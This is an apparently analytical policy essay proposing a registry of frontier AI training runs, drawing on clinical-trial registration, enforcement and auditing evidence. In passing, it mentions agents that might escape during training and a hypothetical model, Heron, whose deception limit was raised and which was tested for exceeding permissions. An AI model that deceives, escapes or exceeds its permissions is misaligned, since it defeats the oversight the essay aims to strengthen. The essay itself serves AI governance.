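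According to the FDA's letter to Duchesnay, the daily fine for late results starts only 30 days after a formal notice, so any delay before the notice adds nothing to the fine. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, republished from the magazine Undark, cites the tracker's estimate that the agency could have collected more than $120 billion. To collect that much, the FDA would have had to send thousands of formal notices promptly, and it has sent about ten.

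UAEM petitioned the FDA to impose fines and to publish its preliminary notices. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to publish the notices but refused to impose fines, citing its discretion over enforcement.

Even a fine collected in full would be tiny next to a frontier AI company's revenue. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, implies about $133,000 a minute. At that rate, OpenAI would earn the $3.65 million in 27 minutes and the $5.4 million in 40. If its annual revenue were only $40 billion, earning the larger sum would take just over an hour.

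The expected cost is even smaller for a run that the developer never registered, because the regulator might not find it. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a $5.4 million fine has an expected cost of $540,000, a fraction of what a company spends on a single large run.

Maximum fines differ widely among existing AI laws. California's 2025 act caps its penalty at $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with a turnover of $70 billion, 3 per cent is $2.1 billion, enough to get its board's attention. A registry should use the European formula and count delays from the day the report is due.

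### The journals' gate

Because investigators want to publish, journal editors can enforce registration without fines or inspectors by refusing to consider unregistered trials. An editor only has to look up the trial's registration number and check that the trial was registered before the first patient enrolled.

Trial registration catches failures because investigators register trials before they know which will succeed. An investigator who hopes to publish any of them has to register all of them, so by the time he learns that one has failed, its entry is already public.

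The journals' rule against publishing unregistered trials depends on editors to enforce it, and Mathieu's team found that leading journals were still publishing such trials in 2008. The rule also requires nothing after registration, so an investigator with an unwelcome result can choose not to write the paper. *Result Publication of Chinese Trials in World Health Organization Primary Registries* found that 35 per cent of the registered Chinese trials it examined had been published, and concluded that registration alone does not raise the publication rate.

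AI developers do not need journals, because they can announce models on their own websites and publish papers when they choose. It is unclear whether registration could be made a condition of something else they need, and whether that would catch a model that never reached the market.

Cloud providers could refuse to start a job above the compute threshold until the customer supplied a registration number. This is the closest match to the journal policy, and it is better in one respect, since the check comes before the run and applies whatever happens to the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers can usually distinguish large-scale training from other work, and estimate how much compute it used, from information they already hold. However, several of the largest developers own their data centres or belong to the company that does, so a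 company such as Google would be checking its own registration.

Hadfield's plan would have commercial customers check that a model is registered, but they can only check models that are offered to them for sale. The check would reach further if a model's registration number became invalid whenever its developer had an overdue report on any other run. A company that failed to report an unsuccessful run then could not sell its successful products.

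Insurers could make registration a condition of coverage and refuse to pay for harm caused by an unregistered run. They have reason to care about models in use and about agents that might escape during training, but little reason to care about a mediocre model on a disconnected server. The richest developers can also do without insurance.

Most of the failures Krieger studied became known because companies announced them. Listed companies must tell investors about events that matter to the share price, so a small biotech firm whose only drug fails has to announce it. A large developer with $70 billion in revenue could reasonably treat the loss of a $200 million run as immaterial, because it is less than 0.3 per cent of that revenue. Securities law would punish the developer for telling investors that a failed model had succeeded, but would not require it to list every model it dropped.

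A company that applies to the FDA to sell a drug must certify that it has met the ClinicalTrials.gov requirements. A government could require a similar certificate before a developer releases a frontier model, covering every training run since the developer's last release. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to account for GPT-6.1 Astra before launching a successor.

This last gate, which holds back a company's next model until it files its missing reports, is the strongest. It works without fines, and the more the next product is worth, the more the company loses by not reporting. But it would be politically difficult, because a government would need the power to hold back a model, and the United States has not given any regulator that power. It also wouldn't affect companies that train models only for their own use.

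Withholding government money is a milder penalty. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) lists the loss of grants among the penalties for missing trial results. The survey of academic centres cites a 2022 audit which found that the National Institutes of Health had not ensured that the trials it funded complied. The institutes have since sent more than 300 letters about possible violations. A government that buys AI services could likewise make reporting a condition of its contracts, but the experience with trials suggests that an agency may not enforce such a condition.

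### The traces a run leaves

All these gates depend on someone knowing that a run took place. A completeness check compares the registry with independent records to find what sponsors never registered. Turner's team could do this because it started from the FDA's files, but the tracker covers only trials already in the registry.

| Kind of trace | Clinical trial | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Permission beforehand | Ethics committee approval; an FDA file for an unapproved drug | None |
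| Place | Contracts with hospitals and clinics | Data centre, power supply or cloud account |
| Equipment | Shipments of the drug | Chip purchases |
| Outsiders who know | Participants and their doctors | Usually nobody |
| Insiders who know | Investigators and trial staff | Engineers and contractors |

In medicine, ethics committees are the most useful source for finding unregistered trials, because they see a trial before it starts and have no stake in its result. Since 2022, Britain's Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics committees, has arranged for drug trials to be registered as part of approving them, so sponsors are unlikely to forget.

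A training run has no such moment of approval, and its physical traces are much less specific. A regulator can learn from chip sales who could do a large run. A cluster of 100,000 chips might draw 100 to 150 megawatts with its cooling and networking, which a power company will notice. But the chips draw power whether they are training a model, running small experiments or answering customers' questions.

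An auditor inside the company could do much better at catching unregistered runs. Financial auditors who suspect that a company has left something out of its accounts start from delivery notes or bank records and look for the matching entry in the accounts. An auditor checking a registry would start from the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips and look for the matching registration.

Suppose Larkmoor owns 100,000 chips and an auditor reviews its logs for 2027. A chip-day is one chip working for one day, so the chips had 36.5 million chip-days available that year.

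| Use of the chips | Million chip-days |
|---|---|
| Heron, as registered | 9.1 |
| Answering customers' questions | 14.0 |
| Jobs too small to register | 7.0 |
| Maintenance and idle time | 3.5 |
| No explanation | 2.9 |

At 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a chip performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. At that rate, the unexplained chip-days could have produced a run of about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the usual American threshold, so the auditor would ask to see the jobs.

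Larkmoor could try to hide the run under another heading, such as serving customers, but the auditor would compare the computation reported there with the company's bills to customers. Ordinary pretraining is also easy to recognise, because thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks, whereas customer demand rises and falls with the time of day. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because much of its computation consists of the model attempting tasks, which looks a good deal like answering customers' questions. As this kind of training grows, checks based on patterns of use will become less reliable.

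Researchers have also worked on checks that don't rely on the company's logs. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a system with three parts:

1. Built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights it is working on, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough records of each run to prove how it produced those weights.
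3. Governments track sales of the chips, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

An inspector would need to examine only a few chips. If a developer used 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for a hidden run, a random sample of 30 would include at least one chip from that run with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. The run would take 231 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips, leaving time for several inspections. The developer would then have to match each snapshot to a registered run.

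This system exists only as a design. It requires chip makers to add the software and make it hard to alter, and inspectors have to be sure that the company has shown them all its chips. To protect the developer's secrets, Shavit also aimed to let an inspector confirm that a run followed the rules without seeing the model or its data. He treated several parts of the problem as open research questions.

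### Staff, auditors and evaluators

Hardware can reveal an unregistered run, but it won't show that a company registered a run as an experiment when it meant to sell the model, or that it discarded the worst test scores, though people inside the company would know.

A large training run involves many people. If 200 employees know that their company has hidden a run, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If fear of losing their jobs cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 18 per cent. The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, which they don't, but it shows that the chance of a report depends heavily on what happens to people who come forward.

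In 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. California's 2025 act protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but its special protections are for staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents, so they would not cover an engineer who kept the chips running.

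The state's general whistleblower law is broader and protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government. It would help a registry only if registration were compulsory, because failing to join a voluntary one breaks no law. A registry act should also cancel any contract term that stops staff from talking to the regulator. It could offer informants a reward, as the US does under its securities law, which entitles them to 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in large cases. Ten per cent of a $5.4 million fine wouldn't tempt many people with valuable shares in the company, which is another reason to base the fine on turnover.

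Outside auditors and evaluators can look for unregistered runs and missing reports without waiting for someone to come forward. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within the developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

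The two roles would suit different parts of a registry. An auditor could visit once or twice a year, check the logs against the entries and sign a statement that the list was complete. An evaluator present during training would see decisions as they were made. She would have known on 2 July 2027 that Larkmoor was raising Heron's deception limit, and could have asked why before the run continued.

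Auditors and evaluators are less independent when the developer they inspect chooses and pays them. Accounting had the same problem, and after Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. For a training-run registry, the regulator could keep a list of approved auditors, assign them to developers and collect the fees itself. Evaluators would also need a contract that let them report a missing entry directly to the regulator without the developer's permission.

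### Few developers and few witnesses

The FDA has trouble policing missing reports because it oversees thousands of sponsors and reviews their cases one by one. A registry of frontier runs would cover perhaps a dozen main developers. If each filed ten entries a year, the regulator would receive 120, and a small office could read every one, call about each late report and visit every company. Developers could not claim for long that they didn't know they had to file.

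Each omission also matters more when there are few runs. In the earlier example of ten similar models, leaving out the three that developers shelved cut the apparent rate of deception almost in half. One unreported trial among thousands rarely has such an effect. A dozen wealthy companies can also put more pressure on a regulator than scattered hospitals can, especially when the government is one of their customers.

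Participants, doctors and ethics committees knew about the trials in the FDA's March mailing, but the results were still missing. Having many witnesses does not ensure that results are reported, though it does make it hard to hide that a trial took place. Detecting hidden runs would be the harder part of the problem for AI. For the known frontier developers, an annual audit of computing logs, with whistleblower protection for staff and an evaluator on site, could do much of what witnesses do in medicine.

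A company the regulator has never heard of could rent chips in several countries, train a model above the threshold and delete it, with perhaps twenty employees and no auditor or evaluator. The cloud provider may be the only outsider that knows about the run, so the law should require providers to report large training jobs themselves, including the customer's name and the compute used, rather than rely on customers to provide a registration number. The regulator could then compare these reports with its list of registered runs.

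## Measuring whether registration works

Late and missing reports show that sponsors often break the rules, but they don't show whether the rules have made medical evidence more reliable. Nobody has run an experiment that registered some trials and not others. Researchers have instead compared trials from before and after a reform, but much else in medicine changed over the same years, so any difference may have other causes.

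### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the National Institutes of Health.

| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
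|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The success rate fell from 57 to 8 per cent. Chance alone would produce a drop this large about once in 2,000 times. Investigators registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before the results came out, and none of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that registration stopped investigators from choosing a favourable outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the main one, those trials could have looked like successes.

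The dates weaken this explanation. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had started before that year, some as early as 1991. Their investigators must have registered them partway through or near the end. Registration could still have committed them to an outcome measure before anyone analysed the data, but it was not the prospective registration that the journal editors later required.

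Kaplan and Irvin tested several other explanations. Later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 60 per cent of the earlier trials and 64 per cent of the later ones used a placebo. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely. A shortage of promising new drugs also seemed unlikely to be the cause, because nearly all the treatments had been studied before.

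Two other explanations for the decline remain possible. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left less for an extra treatment to add. The NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. The paper concludes that it cannot show registration caused the decline.

The results for total deaths are another reason for doubt, because investigators can't easily redefine death. Five of the 24 earlier trials that reported total deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later trials. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the treatments or the patients changed as well as the reporting.

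Trial size may also affect how often trials favour the treatment. Of the 120 very large trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome, and the very large trials tended to have less favourable results than earlier, smaller ones. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* examined fertility trials in four leading journals that already required registration. Between 2010–2015 and 2021–2025, the share without a significant result rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and the share with at least 700 participants rose from 20 to 83 per cent. The trend is weak evidence because only five of the 35 trials fall in the first period, but registration rules can't explain it.

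A study of company drugs found the opposite trend. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* (Phillips, Desai and colleagues, 2017) examined 183 trials behind the approval of heart and diabetes drugs between 2005 and 2014. The FDA judged 76 per cent of trials positive before FDAAA, the 2007 law, and 91 per cent after it. The share of registered trials rose from 70 to 100 per cent over the same period. The sample includes only drugs that won approval, so a high success rate is expected. But the two studies together show that the success rate is a poor measure of whether registration works, because it depends heavily on which treatments people choose to test.

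### Journal articles compared with the FDA's files

A better measure is whether journal articles give the same account of a trial as the FDA's reviewers do. Three research groups, with some members in common, applied this measure to trials from before and after FDAAA. One group did the heart and diabetes study. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) covered 37 drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* (Swanson, Johnston and Ross, 2021) covered 156 high-risk heart devices, such as stents and valves.

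| | Heart and diabetes drugs | Psychiatric and neurological drugs | Heart devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials before and after the law | 105 and 78 | 101 and 41 | 48 and 117 |
| Registered | 70% → 100% | 64% → 100% | 50% → 98% |
| Published in a journal | 89% → 97% | 90% → 100% | 58% → 85% |
| Published articles that agree with the FDA's reading | 84% → 97% | 92% → 98% | 96% → 93% |

Registration and publication rose in all three groups. Accuracy clearly improved only for heart and diabetes drugs, and the small fall for devices could be due to chance. All eight device articles that differed from the FDA's reviews were more favourable than those reviews. If errors were equally likely in either direction, this would happen one time in 256.

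Some of these comparisons rest on little evidence, including the one for psychiatric drugs. Before the law, companies left 10 of 29 unfavourable or unclear trials unpublished and published seven more in a misleading way. After it, there were only six such trials, one of which had a misleading article. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of finding no more than one hidden or misleading result among six trials would have been about 5 per cent, so the improvement is probably real but far from certain.

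In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated their antidepressant study for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The 30 trials involved 13,747 patients. Half were positive, and journals reported all of those accurately. Of the other 15, seven (47 per cent) had articles that agreed with the FDA, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs. The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, so the journals overstated it by about a fifth, down from about a third. When the team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the difference disappeared.

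In that study's list of trials, eight of the 15 unfavourable trials have a registry number. All eight reached a journal, although two appeared only in a combined article that presented them as a success. Of the seven without a number, only one reached a journal. This is what we would expect if registration made trials harder to hide. However, five of the unpublished trials tested a single drug, vilazodone. Journals also required registration, so a company that meant to publish a trial had to register it. The intention to publish may therefore have led companies to register, rather than registration leading them to publish.

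Turner and colleagues add that lawsuits, critical research and public rankings of drug companies might have brought much of the improvement even without new rules. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, and a large trial is harder to leave out of the record. Turner and colleagues' findings overlap with those of Zou and colleagues because three of the four drugs appear in both studies.

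All of these studies start from FDA-approved products, so they leave out abandoned ones. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) partly addresses this by covering 12,240 cancer trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, including some that sponsors stopped early. The share with results in the registry or a journal within two years of completion rose from 5 per cent for trials that ended in or before 2007 to 39 per cent for those that ended in 2017.

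Among trials that reported results, 70 per cent of the stopped trials had posted them only in the registry, compared with 28 per cent of the completed ones. The study has no unregistered trials for comparison, so it can't show what registration achieved. But without somewhere to post results, the findings of more than 1,100 stopped trials would probably have stayed private. This is the best evidence from medicine for outcome reports on abandoned AI models.

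### The sponsor's influence

Registration should also reduce the advantage that a company's drug has in trials the company funds. The economist Tamar Oostrom measured that advantage by comparing trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded and in one of the three trials with other funding.

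In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) found that antidepressants and antipsychotics looked 49 per cent more effective when the drug's maker sponsored the trial. Measurable differences in design, such as dose, length and the patients' age, explained about 4 per cent of the gap, though with a wide margin of error. Adding the unpublished trials she could find reduced the gap by a fifth. Under her strongest assumption, that companies ran four trials for every one in her data, it fell by about 90 per cent.

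The gap narrowed after the journals began to require registration in 2005, and it was smaller for registered trials. But it narrowed gradually and kept narrowing after the 2007 law. Registered trials also took place about ten years later on average than unregistered ones, when norms about publication had changed. When Oostrom separated the effects of registration and publication, the estimate for registration alone was no longer statistically significant. She concludes that registration may work, but that the data can't separate its effect from those of the other reforms.

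Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked for signs of selection in the results themselves. If nobody selects results, about as many should fall just short of the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance as just past it. Among drug trials that sponsors had not preregistered, the number of results jumped at the threshold, which suggests that some sponsors adjusted their analyses or withheld results that narrowly missed it. But companies careful enough to register on time may also be more careful in their analysis, so this doesn't establish that preregistration prevents selection.

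Together, these studies suggest that registration contributed to a real improvement, but they can't show how much. The evidence is strongest on whether readers can find a trial and its results, and weakest on whether the published account is accurate. A decade after FDAAA, Talebi and colleagues found only slightly fewer discrepancies between registry results and journal articles than earlier researchers had.

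### What registration costs

The studies of registration's benefits did not measure how many hours sponsors spend on it, but the cost is probably minor for a large trial. Oostrom cites an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage trial, so paying one person $150,000 to work on a single trial's records for a year would add about 0.4 per cent. The burden is heavier for small studies, but many researchers evidently accept it without being forced to. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,091 trials with a median of 50 participants, most of them at a single site. Only 8 per cent had a legal duty to report, yet investigators registered 64 per cent before or in the month they started, and 81 per cent had results in some form within five years.

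If Cunningham's team is right that companies slowed their trials to wait for rivals' results, the delays cost far more than the registration paperwork.

If Larkmoor's staff spent 500 hours on Heron's entries and outcome report, at $200 an hour, the total of $100,000 would be 0.05 per cent of the cost of a $200 million training run. Extra safety tests would cost more, but the developer would do most of them anyway. A new registry could replace these guesses with data by asking developers to record their hours from the first year.

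### Too few training runs for the same methods

A before-and-after study of AI would have far less data. Out of 120 entries a year, perhaps five would concern abandoned models. If developers now publish useful results for one abandoned model in ten, and a registry raised this to four in ten, a study would need about 32 abandoned models from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. At five a year, that means more than six years of data for each period.

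Agencies also have no list of the models that developers dropped before 2026. A registry could build one by requiring each developer to submit a one-time, confidential list of the large runs it had abandoned in the previous three years. GSK's settlement with New York had a similar provision for older trials.

A regulator would need measures that are informative even with so few cases. It should also define failure in advance, for the same reason that trial investigators name a primary outcome. The failure thresholds below are proposals, shown with the closest comparable figures from medicine.

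| Measure | Nearest figure in medicine | Failure for a training-run registry |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reports on time | 39% of cancer trials ending in 2017 had results within two years | Under 90% by the third year, for released or abandoned models taken separately |
| Agreement with system cards | 26% of 94 phase 3 trials had no discrepancy with their articles | An undeclared change to a safety test in more than one card in ten, or six undeclared differences that all favour the model |
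| Abandoned models found only by outsiders | 7 of 15 unfavourable trials of newer antidepressants had no registry number | Two in any three years, or one that the developer hid on purpose |
| Safety findings that another developer used | Companies more than doubled the rate at which they ended similar projects after a rival's failure | No documented use after ten reports of safety problems |

**Reports on time.** The share of reports filed on time is the easiest measure to calculate and the easiest to misread. Suppose that 26 reports fall due in a year, 20 for released models and six for abandoned ones. Developers file 19 of the 20 on time, but only three of the six. The overall rate is 85 per cent, even though half of the reports on abandoned models, which the registry exists to collect, are late. If lateness were unrelated to abandonment, at least three of the four late reports would concern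 abandoned models only about 3 per cent of the time. The regulator should therefore publish separate rates for released and abandoned models.

A high reporting rate would not prove that the reports were accurate. For heart devices, the share of trials with results in the registry rose from 15 to 84 per cent after the law, but journal articles agreed with the FDA no more often than before.

When a developer releases a model, anyone with access to the registry could compare the tests in the model's system card with those in its registry entry. The comparison should concentrate on safety tests that the card leaves out, settings that changed without notice, and scores that differ, rather than count every mismatch. Most trials in the Talebi study had at least one mismatch, but many were small, such as a slightly different average age.

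Checking whether errors favour the model would be informative even with few cards. If errors were equally likely to go either way, six in a row would favour the model once in 64 times. This check could have clarified the launch figures for GPT-6 Astra, which changed within hours.

This measure can't directly test the report on an abandoned model, because that model has no system card. The system card of a later model built on the same base could provide an indirect check if it described the fault that made the developer drop the earlier model. A developer could also pass the check by registering vague plans, so the regulator would have to reject vague plans.

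**Models found by outsiders.** Journalists, former employees and auditors will sometimes learn of abandoned models by themselves. Checking each one against the registry gives a rough estimate of how many runs are missing. Biologists use the same method to count animals, by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of the next catch already have marks:

all abandoned runs ≈ (runs in the registry × runs known to outsiders) ÷ runs on both lists

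If the registry holds 20 abandoned runs, and outsiders know of six, five of which are in the registry, the total number of abandoned runs is about 20 × 6 ÷ 5, or 24. About four are missing from the registry, including the one that outsiders found.

The method probably undercounts missing runs, because it assumes that outsiders are as likely to hear about an unregistered run as a registered one, and a company that hides a run from a regulator will also hide it from reporters. Even if all six models known to outsiders were in the registry, up to 39 per cent of abandoned runs could still be missing, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. A single deliberate omission should therefore count as failure, and several years with no known omissions should count as success only if an auditor has also checked the computing logs.

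GPT-6.1 Astra shows how to apply the rule. The press reported that OpenAI had shelved it before any outcome report would have been due. If it had been registered, the news story would have been an early notice, not a failure. Otherwise, the story would have revealed the gap that a registry is supposed to close.

The last measure, whether other developers used a run's findings, comes closest to the purpose of the registry but is the hardest to verify. When a developer registers a new run, the form could ask which outcome reports its staff had read and what they changed as a result. Developers might claim to have learned something to please the regulator, so a claim should count only if there is evidence of a change. After Heron's report, for example, another company might add a test for exceeding permissions, lower its deception limit or drop a training method, and cite the report in its entry.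 The regulator could check whether the company had already planned the change before Larkmoor filed the report.

The registry would succeed on this measure only if a developer found or prevented a safety problem that it would otherwise have missed. Stopping a run to save money would not count, even though drug companies often react to rivals' failures that way. One such safety case could matter a great deal. Kaplan and Irvin cite an estimate that the Women's Health Initiative trial of hormone treatment, which had an unwelcome result, returned about $140 for every dollar it cost.

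If other developers made no use of ten safety reports, that would not by itself show that the reports were worthless. The public versions might leave out the training method, or the faults might be specific to one company's models. Before closing the registry, the regulator should let a few researchers read the full reports and judge whether other developers could have used them.
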